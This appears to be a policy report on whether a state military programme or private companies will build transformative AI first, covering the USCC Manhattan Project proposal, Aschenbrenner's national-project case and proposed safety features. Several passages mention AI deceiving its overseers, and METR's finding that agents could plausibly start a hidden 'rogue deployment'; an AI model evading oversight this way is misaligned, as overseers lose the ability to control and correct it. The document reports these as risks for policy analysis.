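# Military or corporate: the race to build transformative AI first, and whether outsiders can influence it through government

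## What the race is about and who is in it

Companies and states are competing to be the first to build transformative AI, meaning artificial intelligence powerful enough to reshape economies and the conduct of war. Private companies train the most capable systems today. Armed forces and intelligence agencies are customers of these companies and might one day compete with them.

Some people fear that a military programme will build transformative AI first, and others fear that a large company will. Even people who share one of these fears disagree about what to do, especially about whether anyone outside the companies and the state can influence the outcome through government, by testifying, answering a call for comment or pressing for a law. The disagreement is partly about facts and partly the result of people using "AGI", "military" and "first" in different senses.

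### The finishing line

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that matches or exceeds human ability across nearly all cognitive tasks. There is no agreed test for it. The research organisation RAND and Perry World House, a centre at the University of Pennsylvania, commissioned a set of essays on the subject and let each contributor choose a definition. The resulting volume, Kreps, Brundage and colleagues' *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), reports that most of the definitions describe a system that does valuable tasks at least as well as a person, over a general range of work and with some autonomy. The editors found no common meaning for "race" either. They note that Colin Kahl and Jim Mitre have counted five separate races between the United States and China alone.

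Transformative AI is AI that would change society as much as the industrial revolution did, whether or not it meets a definition of AGI. A system that could only write software and design drugs might transform an economy while still failing at much of what an office manager does. An AGI might change little for years if it cost more to run than the people it replaced. Armies and treasuries care about these effects, but the effects take time to appear, so it may not be clear at first who has won a race to transformative AI.

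A frontier developer is an organisation that trains the most capable AI models of its time, and its lead is how far it is ahead of the next developer. The US government has its own category, "covered frontier models". The White House's Executive Order 14409, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (June 2026), requires agencies to set the threshold for this category using classified tests of cyber capability, which is roughly how well a model can attack or defend computer systems. A model could therefore qualify even if it is mediocre at everything else. The director of the National Security Agency (NSA), the Pentagon's signals intelligence service, decides which models meet the threshold.

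The US government's vocabulary has also moved away from that of researchers, who use "superintelligence" to mean a hypothetical system well beyond human ability. NASA followed the researchers' usage in a 2021 ethics framework, which treated "artificial super intelligence" as a category distinct from AGI, according to FedScoop's *NASA appears to step back from the term ‘artificial general intelligence’*. On 29 September 2026, President Donald Trump signed the White House's *Inaugurating The Era Of Super Intelligence* (2026), an order directing federal agencies to write "super intelligence" or "SI" instead of "artificial intelligence" or "AI". The full text, which Hindustan Times printed in *Donald Trump issues order ‘inaugurating era of Super Intelligence’*, gives the new term the same legal meaning as the old one. That meaning covers any machine-based system that makes predictions, recommendations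 or decisions towards goals that people set, including spam filters.

The order leaves existing regulations and contracts unchanged, but it gives the president's science adviser 60 days to propose a new statutory definition, which could extend the change further. Agencies complied quickly. The Navy gave its commands 30 days to check their public releases and internal websites, as *U.S. Navy Mandates Shift in All Official Communications* reports, and the National Science Foundation and the National Institutes of Health announced their own changes. The new term does not reflect a technical milestone. Some experts call it more aspirational than accurate, according to Terrill (2026) in *What AI’s rebrand to ‘super intelligence’ means for the Pentagon*.

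### Armies, companies, and companies under direction

A military programme is an AI effort that a defence or intelligence body funds, directs and controls, so a product that it only buys does not count. The Pentagon's flagship AI software, the Maven Smart System, brings together intelligence and battlefield data for commanders. The Pentagon's AI office runs it, but the company Palantir built it, as Vincent (2026) notes in *Questions about DOD's frontier AI organization linger after Trump-ordered rebrand*. The same office developed GenAI.mil, a platform that gives service members access to commercial generative models, according to UA.News' *Pentagon renames AI office the Superintelligence Office*. Neither system is an attempt to train an AGI.

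Judging by what its Super Intelligence Office supports, the Pentagon is a very large customer. ExecutiveGov's *DOW CDAO Rebrands as Super Intelligence Office* lists Maven, GenAI.mil and a data platform for which the department hired Accenture in July to do $821 million of integration and support work. The same article quotes the office's head, Cameron Stanley, who describes the grander aim of harnessing "sovereign Super Intelligence" for "decisive military superiority."

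An independent company raises its own money, picks its own products and answers to its owners. A company under state direction falls between that and a military programme. It keeps its shareholders and its name, but officials shape what it builds, whom it serves or how it guards its secrets. Under soft nationalisation, the state gradually gains this control through contracts, rules, security powers or shareholdings, without taking the company over. A national project goes further than soft nationalisation, to a single state-led effort to build AGI. Either the military or a civilian agency could run it.

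Observers cannot tell from the technology alone whether a military or a company developed it. In their chapter in Kreps and colleagues, Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe argue that AI's civilian and military uses are deeply integrated and often functionally identical. Nuclear technology, by contrast, needs distinctive facilities that inspectors can observe. Distinguishing a military AI programme from a company with a defence contract requires information about budgets, contracts and the chain of command, which states and companies prefer to keep private.

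### Four meanings of "first"

Building transformative AI first can mean training the system, owning it, deciding who may use it, or being the first to use it for military purposes. Different organizations can do each of these. The American government did the equivalent of all four with the atomic bomb, and people who compare AI to the bomb tend to assume that a single body will do so again.

Suppose a laboratory in London trains the first AGI and its American parent company owns it. The parent joins the voluntary scheme that Executive Order 14409 told agencies to design. Under that scheme, the government may have access to a covered model for up to 30 days before other trusted partners receive it, and officials help choose those partners. Officials now have a large say in who may use a system they neither trained nor own. The Pentagon then connects the system to Maven, and an American command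 becomes the first to plan operations with it. Alternatively, a foreign intelligence service steals a copy and uses it to plan operations before the Americans do.

In that story, "a company won" and "the military had it first" are both true, and people who describe it differently may still agree on every event. The roles were also not fixed. The order leaves participation to the developers and disclaims any authority for mandatory licensing or clearance of new models, so the company in the example could have declined the scheme and chosen its own partners.

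### The two fears

People who fear a military winner worry about secrecy and an arms race. Outside scientists cannot check a secret system for faults, voters cannot object to it, and rival states prepare for the worst because they don't know how advanced it is. People who fear a corporate winner worry about a rush for profit and about unaccountable private power. If only one company had transformative AI, it could decide which firms, hospitals and governments got access and at what price, and voters could not remove its directors.

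Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy (2018), in *Beyond MAD?*, drew an early distinction between two kinds of AI arms race. In one, militaries compete over autonomous weapons and other narrow systems. In the other, state, corporate and rogue actors compete to build the world's first AGI.

Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy began their case about states with an "oracle", a machine that can answer questions but cannot act. Even this would let a government work through every scenario in a negotiation or conflict, using past cases and current intelligence. A state could use such advice to improve global coordination for everyone's benefit, but they thought this unlikely, given the nationalist turn in many countries' elections. A state seeking influence would gain a "potentially incalculable advantage", and other states would pursue the same advantage. Ramamoorthy and Yampolskiy expected catastrophe unless there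 was some way to keep the balance of power stable. They did not trust mutually assured destruction, the nuclear stand-off in their title, to prevent it. A belligerent state's AGI might work out how to wreck a rival's economy or spread code that disabled its power grid.

They said less about companies. They wrote that industry was already "the face of AI research" and that the rewards of being first would tempt some firms to compromise on safety. Their example was the 1986 Challenger disaster, before which managers and engineers had held very different views of the space shuttle's risks. The example is awkward because those managers worked for NASA, a government agency that doesn't seek profit. They also warned that states might cut corners to be first. The pressure to rush therefore applies to both states and companies, and the corporate case differs in whom the winner answers to.

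Rogue actors, meaning individuals or small groups with no national or corporate agenda, alarmed them because nobody would oversee the work. They cited WannaCry, the malicious software that locked up computers worldwide in 2017 even though its makers seem to have been poorly organised. They accepted that such groups might lack the resources to build an AGI but thought it unwise to count on that. Training a leading model is now so expensive that this is the least likely of the three cases, though a group could still steal one.

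In Kreps and colleagues, AI policy researcher Miles Brundage argues that rivalry pushes companies and countries to skimp on safety and security, and that this is already happening in the commercial sector. Political scientist Sarah Kreps argues that the greatest danger comes before AGI arrives, when states do not know how far their rivals have got and may miscalculate. That is probably the best argument against a secret military programme, because its secrecy would add to the uncertainty.

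James Fearon, another political scientist in the volume, doubts that building AGI first would bring as large a military advantage as people suppose. To neutralise a rival's nuclear weapons, AGI would have to enable either a disarming first strike or a perfect defence. Both are enormously complex and neither can be tested in advance, while the rival can respond with decoys, randomised movements or systems cut off from any network. Even a state with a huge AGI-driven advantage in wealth and conventional arms could not safely invade a nuclear power. Fearon worries more about individuals and small groups using AGI to make biological or chemical weapons, which makes rogue actors a concern as users of AGI rather than as its builders.

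His argument seems strong on the weapons but less reassuring about the people in charge of them. Karl Mueller, also in the collection, replies in effect that stability depends on what leaders believe. A government convinced that its rival is about to neutralise its deterrent may strike first, even if the rival could never have done so. Similarly, governments can enter an arms race because they believe there is a prize to win, whether or not it exists.

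Vincent found in November 2026 that the Pentagon's AI office had cut its website's leadership page to two names, and spokespeople would not confirm who was running Maven. Withholding names is far from hiding an AGI project, but it shows how little outsiders may learn even about a programme whose existence is public.

### Openings and levels of influence

In this report, an outsider is anyone who neither runs a frontier developer nor decides state policy, such as a researcher, a campaign group, a rank-and-file employee, a voter or a smaller state. Public-sector engagement is any attempt by people outside government to inform or persuade it. Some of it is uninvited, such as an open letter. The rest goes through a government opening, which is an occasion when a government invites outside views or reconsiders its role in AI.

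Outsiders have an opening when officials hold workshops, as the White House did in 2016, or publish a draft for written comment. They also have one when legislators hold hearings, open investigations or draft bills, and when governments set up new committees, task forces or advisory bodies. More openings seemed likely after the American midterm elections of November 2026, in which Democrats won both houses of Congress. *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup* (Lau, Frame and colleagues, 2026) describes incoming committee chairs pledging to investigate AI companies and a debate over a special House panel on AI. Some of those chairs were reportedly lobbying against the panel to protect their own committees' jurisdiction. In *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026), the law firm Crowell & Moring sees support in both parties for safety rules on frontier models but,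 with a Republican still in the White House, will not predict what can become law or when.

Government work on AI can be open to some people and closed to others. Executive Order 14409 directed agencies to design their testing scheme "with AI developers", but its text gives campaigners and the public no role in the design. In October Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force led by Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence. *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton* (Carter, 2026) names the vice president and the treasury secretary among its members, and the other members ExecutiveGov lists are also serving officials.

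Claims about influence often blur together results of very different size, which can be sorted into four levels: being heard, changing an official text, changing what a developer does, and changing who is first. Take a researcher who wants outside inspectors in every AGI project. She is heard if a committee calls her to testify and its staff read her evidence. She changes a text if an inspection clause goes into the bill. She changes what a developer does if a company admits inspectors it would otherwise have kept out. She changes who is first only if the inspections slow one developer enough for another to overtake it, a result she may not want.

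Success at one level does not guarantee success at the next. The order on "super intelligence" changed official language across the federal government, but the Pentagon's AI programmes, contracts and partnerships continued as before. Influence can also skip a level, as when employees persuade their company to drop a project without any change in the law.

### The position in late 2026

Companies train the leading models, and the US government buys them, tests them and has at times restricted them. Both civilian agencies and the military use models they buy from these companies. America.gov, a federal services portal that Trump launched in September, runs on Google's Gemini and xAI's Grok, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*, and the Pentagon plans to add more models to GenAI.mil. The NSA's director makes the final decision on which models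 count as frontier models for the government's purposes. US agencies now officially call AI "super intelligence", and the Pentagon's Chief Digital and Artificial Intelligence Office has been renamed the Super Intelligence Office, with the same mission as before.

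## The case for a national project led by the state or its military

Supporters of a national project want the American state to take charge of AI development before AGI arrives. They think it is dangerous for companies to build the most powerful AI while the government merely buys it, and some also think this arrangement cannot last. Under the main proposals, the government would pay the companies, direct their work and guard the results, roughly as it does with firms that build bombers. Soldiers and civil servants would not have to train the models themselves.

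### The commission's proposal

The idea gained official backing in November 2024 from the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC), an advisory body that Congress created in 2000 to study how trade with China affects national security. The first of the 32 recommendations in USCC's *2024 Report to Congress* (2024) is that Congress fund a "Manhattan Project-like program" for "racing to and acquiring" AGI.

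The commission wanted Congress to give the executive branch the authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also wanted Congress to direct the secretary of defense to give a "DX Rating", the top grade in the Pentagon's system for ranking orders, to items that AI development depends on. Suppliers must fill DX orders before any others, so a company that makes chips or electrical transformers might have to serve the AGI project ahead of its commercial customers.

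The recommendation leaves open who would run the project. Commissioner Michael Kuiken told Axios in *U.S.-China commission pushes race to AGI* (2025) that the work would have to go through contracts with AI companies and that the commission had "sort of left that to the executive branch". He noted that the Apollo programme and the Manhattan Project had also relied on contracts with industry. However, the Army directed the Manhattan Project's contractors, and none of them owned the bombs. The recommendation does not settle whether a company would own an AGI it built under contract, or who could use it.

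Digital Watch's *Congressional panel pushes for AI investment to counter China* noted that the commission gave no specific funding plans either. The commission's definition of AGI also sets two standards in one sentence, requiring the system to be at least as good as people in every cognitive domain and to surpass the sharpest human minds at every task. A machine that equalled a good engineer, lawyer and chemist would meet the first standard but not the second, so Congress would need to know which standard applied to the machine it was funding.

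All 12 commissioners approved the report. They voted on the whole document, which covers topics from consumer goods to Taiwan, so the vote does not show how strongly each felt about AGI.

In February 2025 the commissioners were still presenting the proposal to the administration and to Congress, which was mostly occupied with its budget bill. The commission's priorities then changed, and its top recommendation in 2025 was a new federal body for economic statecraft, according to The Tribune's *US-China Commission flags 10 urgent recommendations for US Congress*. Its 2026 report, published on 18 November, makes 30 recommendations, with AI, chips and data security prominent, according to Radio Free Asia's *美国会对华年度报告出炉* (2026). Companies were still building the frontier models at that point.

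### Aschenbrenner's argument

The fullest case for a national project is *Situational Awareness*, which Leopold Aschenbrenner published in June 2024, a few months before the commission made its case. Aschenbrenner had worked on an OpenAI team that studied how to control AI smarter than people. He had since founded an investment firm focused on AGI, according to his profile at the Stanford Digital Economy Lab (2024). The firm gives him a financial interest in his forecast.

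Aschenbrenner's argument depends heavily on how fast he expects AI to progress. Axios' *Leopold Aschenbrenner's "Situational Awareness"* (2024) lists "Trust the trendlines" first among the takeaways from his 165 pages. In the chapter on government, Situational Awareness' *IV. The Project*, he predicts that AI agents will widely automate software engineering and other office jobs by 2027 or 2028. He expects AI systems to then take over AI research and make a decade's advances in a year, which he calls an intelligence explosion. He expects superintelligence by 2030. He concedes that ordinary regulation might be appropriate if AI developed more slowly.

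Aschenbrenner thinks superintelligence would make the whole American arsenal obsolete, probably by the early 2030s, and that "a lead of months" could decide a war. He gives priority to defending against superhuman hackers, engineered diseases, and swarms of stealthy drones that might destroy the American nuclear deterrent before anyone could use it. Fearon's doubts about disarming strikes count against the drone threat, but less against the other two, because hacking or disease could badly harm a country even if its missiles remained safe.

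Another argument for a state-led project is the risk of theft. A trained model is a very large set of numbers, called weights, and anyone who copies the weights has the model. Aschenbrenner argues that no private company could protect them from an all-out Chinese espionage effort, so China would soon have whatever an American company built, and less capable states might get it later. Protecting the weights would require extreme vetting of researchers, constant monitoring, work inside secure government facilities and physical defence of the data centres.

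Others share this worry. *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), another study of how a national project might work, describes the leading American laboratories as "almost certainly CCP-penetrated", meaning that the Chinese Communist Party has agents or access inside them. This is a judgement, not a documented case. RAND researchers offer more cautious support, finding that companies may need government help to stop a determined state from stealing model weights.

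The House Homeland Security Committee (2026) found in November that much of China's apparent progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Extraction usually means asking a model large numbers of questions and training another model on the answers, which can be done without stealing the first model's weights. Guards and vetted staff would do little to stop this while the model was on sale. A national project could prevent it by keeping its best model off the market, but hospitals, universities and outside safety researchers would then have to do without the model too.

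Aschenbrenner thinks the need to prevent theft is enough to justify state control. Security alone does not seem to be enough, because private defence contractors already guard secrets under government rules, and an AI company could in principle accept the same conditions for its weights. His case for state control depends on a separate argument about who should be in command. He argues that superintelligence would at first be the most powerful weapon in existence, and that democracies have decided that elected governments should control such weapons. He compares leaving it to a start-up with "letting Uber just improvise" the atomic bomb.

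His project would still look fairly commercial. Aschenbrenner expects an arrangement like the Pentagon's with Boeing or Lockheed Martin, or a joint venture between the government, the cloud providers and the AI laboratories, which would merge more or less voluntarily. A core team of a few hundred researchers would move to a secure site. The government would keep control of military uses. Once the dangerous period had passed, the companies would develop civilian ones, as Boeing used its work on long-range bombers to build the 707 airliner. He notes that private companies would have a far larger role than they do in nuclear weapons, where they make components but may never possess a finished weapon.

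Aschenbrenner says his main claim, that the state will step in whether or not anyone recommends it, is "not normative, but descriptive." His historical examples show governments responding late and then suddenly. After Einstein's letter to President Roosevelt in 1939, the physicist Enrico Fermi waited months for a grant of $6,000, and the full atomic effort began only in December 1941. In March 2020, the United States went from dismissing Covid to shutting down within weeks. He argues that if a takeover is coming anyway, it should come early, because officials will need a couple of years to secure the laboratories and build an effective team.

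He expected the project to start between late 2026 and 2028, so it is too soon to call the forecast wrong. By the end of 2026 the US government had a voluntary testing scheme and a new task force, which is more involvement than in 2024 but much less than a merged laboratory would require. His examples show that governments sometimes mobilise suddenly for a new technology, but they are clearly a biased sample because he doesn't count the technologies for which governments never did.

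In March 2026 Sam Altman, the chief executive of OpenAI, said that it might be better if AGI were a government project, though he doubted that this would happen. The remark is striking because such a project would absorb his company. But he was not offering to hand the company over, and he risked little by saying this if he thought nobody would ask him to give it up.

### Spending a lead on caution

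People who worry mainly about AI escaping human control have a different reason to want a single project. A developer far enough ahead can slow down without being overtaken.

Suppose an American company is two months ahead of its nearest American rival and a year ahead of the best Chinese developer. Its engineers find signs that their next model may deceive the people overseeing it, and they want three months to investigate. If the company waits, it loses first place to a rival that may not check for the same fault. If the American companies had merged into one project, the same delay would leave it nine months ahead of China. Aschenbrenner describes this as the ability to "spend some of our lead" on safety, which competing laboratories could do only if they all agreed.

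The example works only if the lead is real and secure. If China had stolen the weights, the year's lead would be worth nothing. The project's leaders would also have to know roughly how far behind their rival was and be willing to wait. Situational Awareness imagines a scene in which the safety tests are ambiguous, the project is considering a three-month delay, and intelligence arrives that China has stolen the weights and is racing ahead. Aschenbrenner is not confident that a government would handle this competently, but he thinks start-ups would do worse.

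A merger alone would therefore not make the work safer. In *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project*, Hastings-Woodhouse (2025) set out what else would be needed. She interviewed experts in AI safety and governance and assumed, without endorsing the idea, that the US government had brought AGI development under its direct control. She thinks centralization could help mainly because a single project can set one threshold for stopping, whereas companies that set their own are under pressure to relax them when a less careful competitor pulls ahead.

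She proposes seven features, several of which are meant to get bad news to people who can act on it. Technical teams would report to the project's leaders at regular intervals, whenever they increased computing power by a set amount, and whenever a model showed a listed dangerous ability. Staff who disagreed with a decision could challenge it anonymously through a representative, and a panel would have to resolve the dispute rather than just note it. She takes this process from the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American reactors. An internal audit team would check whether the safety rules worked, and a separate team would estimate the chance of catastrophe at each stage.

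The most detailed features are those for stopping training runs. Even a junior engineer could halt a run by going to one designated person. The engineer might then have to justify the halt to the audit and risk teams within an hour, and longer pauses would need approval from more senior people, up to the project's board. The president could also order a halt. Hastings-Woodhouse recognises that a saboteur could abuse the power to halt runs, but she thinks the risk is worth taking if a dangerous model might act before a committee could meet.

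Her project would also stop at fixed checkpoints unless the board voted to continue. The board would consist of civilian technical experts, and Congress would give it legal power to block a new model. The checkpoints would come before and after the main training phase, before the project's own staff start using the model, and before the model gets access to more systems or data. At each one, the technical team must show that the system is safe for its next use by presenting a safety case, a structured argument supported by evidence.

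The remaining features deal with foreign rivals and with AI that does research. An intelligence division would track other countries' progress and plan for crises. A national laboratory outside the project's secret core would develop ways to check whether countries were keeping an agreement to limit AI. The board would approve limits on how much AI systems could speed up the project's research. Hastings-Woodhouse points out that if they made the research thirty times faster, people might need thirty times as many hours to review it.

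She wants the project to remain able to abandon the goal of building AGI quickly. If it paused because of a grave and lasting danger, the United States should tell China, offer evidence that China could verify where possible, and seek a treaty. Nobody can yet write a full safety case for models much more advanced than today's, so she expects following her rules would delay AGI.

The commission's programme seems unlikely to accept this. Its stated purpose was to race, and a director whom Congress had funded to reach AGI first would have good reason to treat a six-month pause as failure. The safety argument supports a national project only if the law that creates it protects people who call for a halt. The atomic bomb project is a discouraging precedent. Its scientists went ahead with the first test despite a small perceived risk of igniting the atmosphere. Hastings-Woodhouse notes that several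 of them later blamed the project's haste largely on mistaken assessments of German and Soviet progress. Partly for this reason, she would keep the people who assess foreign progress separate from those building AGI.

### The evidence that China was racing

The commission is open to the same criticism. Its member Jacob Helberg told Reuters that China was "racing towards AGI", but critics who went through the almost 800-page report found AGI mentioned only in the recommendations. They also found elementary mistakes, including references to "ChatGPT-3", a product that never existed. Helberg was not disinterested, because he was a senior adviser to the chief executive of Palantir, which built Maven.

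The chapter behind the recommendation, USCC's *U.S.-China Competition in Emerging Technologies* (2024), gives him little support. In its key findings, the commission judged that the United States led in AI models and total computing power and, with its allies, had the advantage in advanced chips. It described China as having "mixed success". The commission found many Chinese efforts to develop advanced models, some run by the government. But every large AI company develops such models, and the commission did not identify a state programme aimed at AGI in those findings.

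Kuiken replied that waiting for proof would be a mistake. He had told his fellow commissioners to assume that China's progress might surprise them at any time, and not to rely on the intelligence agencies for a warning. Two months after the report came out, the Chinese company DeepSeek released its R1 model, which set off a fall in American technology shares and looked like the surprise he had in mind. Hastings-Woodhouse is less convinced, citing later analysis suggesting that R1's performance could have been predicted from existing trends, and evidence that Western observers have tended to overestimate Chinese AI.

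Kuiken's rule is flawed because no evidence could count against it. Under the rule, America should race whether China looks advanced or backward, since a China that looks backward may be about to surprise everyone. This uncertainty is a good reason to spend more on intelligence and on guarding the laboratories, which would be worthwhile whatever China is doing. It is a much weaker reason for a crash programme, partly because such a programme might provoke China to race.

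The commission's later work has not supplied evidence that China is sprinting to AGI. *Two Loops* (2026), a paper by a USCC staff working group, describes China gaining an advantage by using AI across its factories and collecting the data this produces. The working group warned that controls on the computing power used to train models might not prevent this. According to UA.News' *US Commission Says China Seeks Nvidia Chips for Military AI* (2026), the commission's 2026 report says that China's armed forces are seeking Nvidia's best chips and that China is still significantly behind in computing power. None of this reveals what Chinese leaders intend, since a country can be behind and still be racing.

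Aschenbrenner's version holds up better against this objection than the commission's because it does not depend on China having been racing in 2024. It assumes only that China could steal the result when it matters. This makes protecting the weights urgent but gives no particular reason to build AGI faster.

### Power in a few hands

The people who controlled a single project would have no domestic rival. A president might use it to monitor opponents or to evade the courts, or a small group inside the project might turn it against the president. If there were several developers, someone refused service by one could at least go to another.

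Aschenbrenner answers by comparing the project with the corporate alternative. If a private laboratory built superintelligence, its chief executive might be able to overthrow the government, and he does not trust company boards to prevent it. Special governance structures at AI laboratories, he writes, "collapsed the first time they were tested". He presumably means OpenAI, whose board dismissed Altman in November 2023 but had him back within days. The American military could already seize power, but a long-established system of courts, laws and officers who would refuse illegal orders prevents it, and nobody proposes giving nuclear weapons to private companies as a safer arrangement. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach quotes him as saying that American checks and balances "have held for over 200 years".

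He would add some checks. Congress would have to approve the money, and he suggests the Senate confirm the project's senior officials, since the Manhattan Project was kept secret even from the vice president. Allied democracies could join under an arrangement like the wartime Quebec Agreement, in which Britain and the United States promised not to use atomic bombs against others without each other's consent.

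Aschenbrenner's argument is persuasive as a reply to anyone who would leave superintelligence to one unsupervised company. But the system he trusts has always depended on large numbers of people. A general's refusal matters because an illegal order needs soldiers to carry it out. Aschenbrenner recognizes the problem in a footnote about companies, where he observes that a chief executive's coup would not need the employees' cooperation because AI would have replaced most of them. The same would be true of a president whose AI systems had replaced most of the officers and officials who might refuse, and we can learn little about that situation from two centuries of experience.

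Hastings-Woodhouse says that the concentration of power deserves serious attention and already exists among a handful of technology companies, but she leaves it largely outside her paper. She does limit the board to technical safety, so that it would not also decide how to use the AI. Her partial model for appointments is the board that oversees safety at nuclear weapons facilities, where the Senate confirms members and no party may hold more than three of the five seats. She also says the project should prepare for a coup from within, which might require an emergency shutdown or military intervention. Military intervention assumes that the armed forces could still act without the project's AI, but Aschenbrenner's plan is to rebuild them around it.

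## The case for leaving development to companies

People who want to leave AI development to companies also fear concentrated power. Aschenbrenner would let the government control the most powerful AI and trust courts, Congress and officers who refuse orders to restrain the government. His opponents would rather the government never had that control. They also expect companies that compete for customers to build better systems and make them available to more people.

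### Competition and state power

In 2026 the R Street Institute, a free-market American think tank, argued against both "hard" nationalisation, in which the government owns AI companies outright, and "soft" versions, in which it takes shares or a cut of the profits. Senator Bernie Sanders had already called for the government to own half of the large AI companies, and Trump administration officials had reportedly held early talks with OpenAI and Anthropic about the government taking shares in them.

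R Street argues on economic grounds that nobody knows in advance which technical approach or product will work. When many companies try different ones, customers and investors abandon the failures, but an official who backs one company may be stuck with a bad choice. A few years ago, the public had never heard of some of today's leading AI companies, so a government choosing partners then could easily have overlooked them.

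R Street also expects favouritism. It cites the economist Alfred Kahn, who observed in 1971 that regulators responsible for an industry's performance come to equate the public interest with that of the existing companies. President Carter later appointed Kahn to the Civil Aeronautics Board, which controlled airline routes, and Kahn concluded that the only effective remedy was to abolish the board. AI companies partnered with the state might likewise compete for officials' favour and use it to keep newcomers out.

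The airline example is better evidence of favouritism than of how competitive AI would be without it. A new airline could start with a few leased aircraft, but a new frontier AI company needs data centres that few investors can pay for. The AI market might therefore settle on two or three companies even if the government did not intervene.

The political argument is that a government cannot easily use AI to censor people who can switch to a model it doesn't control. The Trump administration used its special stake in US Steel to stop the company from closing an unprofitable plant in Illinois, and R Street expects officials with a stake in an AI company to put similar pressure on the company over its models' answers. R Street also cites Brendan Carr, the chairman of the Federal Communications Commission, who threatened broadcasters' licences over their coverage of the Iran war. But the government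 doesn't own those broadcasters, so private ownership is evidently not enough protection. R Street would accept taxes and regulations that apply to everyone, so its main objection seems to be to letting officials reward or punish particular companies.

### Questions about a Manhattan Project

The USCC's proposal would have given officials much of that discretion. Its DX rating could cover every chip Nvidia sold and space in existing data centres, though it would not let the government seize a company's property. Critics asked whether the leading laboratories would merge and, if so, who would choose between their technical approaches. They also asked whether the laboratories' many foreign researchers could join, and how the project would fit with the government's attempt to break up Google, the largest owner of AI computing power.

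While companies compete, nobody has to choose one approach for the whole country. OpenAI and Google can each train models in their own way, and if one company's method fails, the other's may still work. If a merged project chose badly, the United States could lose its lead. Critics also doubted that a state-directed race would favour America, since China can build power plants and data centres quickly and could order its companies to pool their chips.

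Their most basic question was whether general-purpose AI models would decide wars at all. The commission's examples included autonomous drones and better target recognition, which may depend more on specialised systems. General-purpose AI might be more like electricity, which every modern army needs but was developed without a Manhattan Project.

### Controlling only the last steps

A government can keep a military advantage without owning the industries behind it. A stealth bomber requires steel, electricity, computers and jet engines, which private companies make and also sell to civilians. A rival with access to these still cannot build the bomber without its blueprints and engineers who know how to assemble it. The government therefore leaves the earlier stages of production largely open and guards the last few. Nuclear weapons are an exception, because the government oversees far more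 of the process.

On this view, an AI model is a component that companies can sell to banks and hospitals as well as armies. The Pentagon would combine it with classified intelligence, war plans and links to weapons, and would need to keep only those secret. Aschenbrenner's own figures give this some support, because much of the useful ability in his example came from what a company built around the model. In 2024 he reported that GPT-4 alone solved about 2% of the problems on a software engineering test, but 14–23% with the added tools of a product called Devin.

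However, such tools are fairly easy to copy. An employee of one AI start-up said a few of its engineers had built effective ones in a few months. A rival that stole the model could probably do the same, though it would still lack the Pentagon's classified data. The model itself is the hardest part to reproduce, because it requires advanced chips and enormous data centres. This gives the government a reason to protect models and chips, but it could do so by restricting chip exports and setting security rules for model weights, without taking over any company.

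The argument fails if the model itself is the weapon, which may already be close to true for hacking. In *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI rated its Astra model "Critical" for cyber danger, the first time it had given any model that rating. OpenAI says that with the right tools and access, Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. A state that obtained an unrestricted copy would need to build little else before attacking a rival's computers. It would still need factories and pilots to use bombers, so the argument could fail for cyberwarfare but hold for most other kinds of war.

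OpenAI planned to release Astra widely but to limit access to its most advanced cyber abilities, at first to a small group of testers. A company therefore took the last step in producing this weapon, which is deciding who gets the unrestricted version. People who favour company-led development must either trust companies to make such decisions well or accept some government control over them.

### Paying for a result

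As a middle course, the state can set a goal and promise to buy the result while companies do the work. The usual model is Operation Warp Speed, the American Covid vaccine programme. The government funded development and ordered doses before anyone knew which vaccines would succeed.

Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, proposed an AI version of Operation Warp Speed in *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (Washington Examiner, 2025). He drew on a workshop at which six forecasters and five policy experts discussed the government's role in advanced AI. The participants doubted the government could manage development directly, because the expertise and leadership were in private companies, but they thought those companies needed its help against foreign spies.

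Laye's target was "AIR-10", an automated AI researcher that could compress ten years of progress into one. The government would define the target, write the tests for it, coordinate computing power, and protect the work from espionage. It would also fund a few ambitious projects at public laboratories and start-ups.

Laye did not mention advance orders, which were central to the vaccine programme. If the government used them, it might agree to pay a fixed price to the first three companies whose systems passed the test and whose weights were secure. It would pay nothing for failures and would not have to pick a technical approach.

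A guaranteed buyer matters less in AI than it did for vaccines. Vaccine makers risked producing millions of doses that nobody could use, but a company would have every reason to build AIR-10 for its own research. A guaranteed buyer would be more useful for things that ordinary customers pay little for, such as protecting weights from a foreign intelligence service. Laye was certain that his plan would produce AIR-10 within a year, but the vaccine precedent is weak evidence for that. Speed may also be the wrong goal, since Hastings-Woodhouse wanted to limit this kind of acceleration.

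### Systems that stay inside the company

Competition spreads the benefits of AI only if companies sell their best systems. Stix, Pistillo and colleagues (2025) explain in *AI Behind Closed Doors* why companies might stop doing so. A system that can do the work of a company's own researchers could be worth more in-house than on the market, and selling it would let rivals use it too. The leading company could then use its best model to build a better one, increasing its lead while its customers had only an older version.

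The evidence that companies are hoarding models is limited. Stix and colleagues note that OpenAI had GPT-4 for six months before releasing it. More recently, Anthropic used Mythos Preview, a model with advanced hacking abilities, internally for at least six weeks before announcing it, according to Maheshwari, O’Brien and colleagues in *Risk Reporting for Developers’ Internal AI Model Use* (2026). Companies need some of this time for safety tests, so a delay does not show that they are hoarding a model.

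Internal use can be dangerous even when brief. Stix and colleagues warned that a company has less incentive to make a model safe when no customer will see it, and that safeguards often make models less capable. Internal use can also bring out faults that tests miss. OpenAI said in *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) that it had paused staff access to an unreleased model after seeing new kinds of failure that its pre-release evaluations had not caught.

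One reply is that governments can demand information without owning companies. California and New York have passed laws requiring companies to report confidentially each quarter on catastrophic risks from their internal use of AI models. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) suggests that companies publish redacted versions, but concedes outsiders can hardly check such reports without access to the models.

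In 2026, METR, a research organisation that tests AI systems for dangerous abilities, got access to the most capable internal models at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) found that AI agents inside the companies plausibly had the ability and the motive to start a small "rogue deployment", in which agents run autonomously without people's knowledge. Outsiders might have found it harder to learn this about a classified government project. But METR could do the work only because all four companies agreed.

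### The Hugging Face break-in

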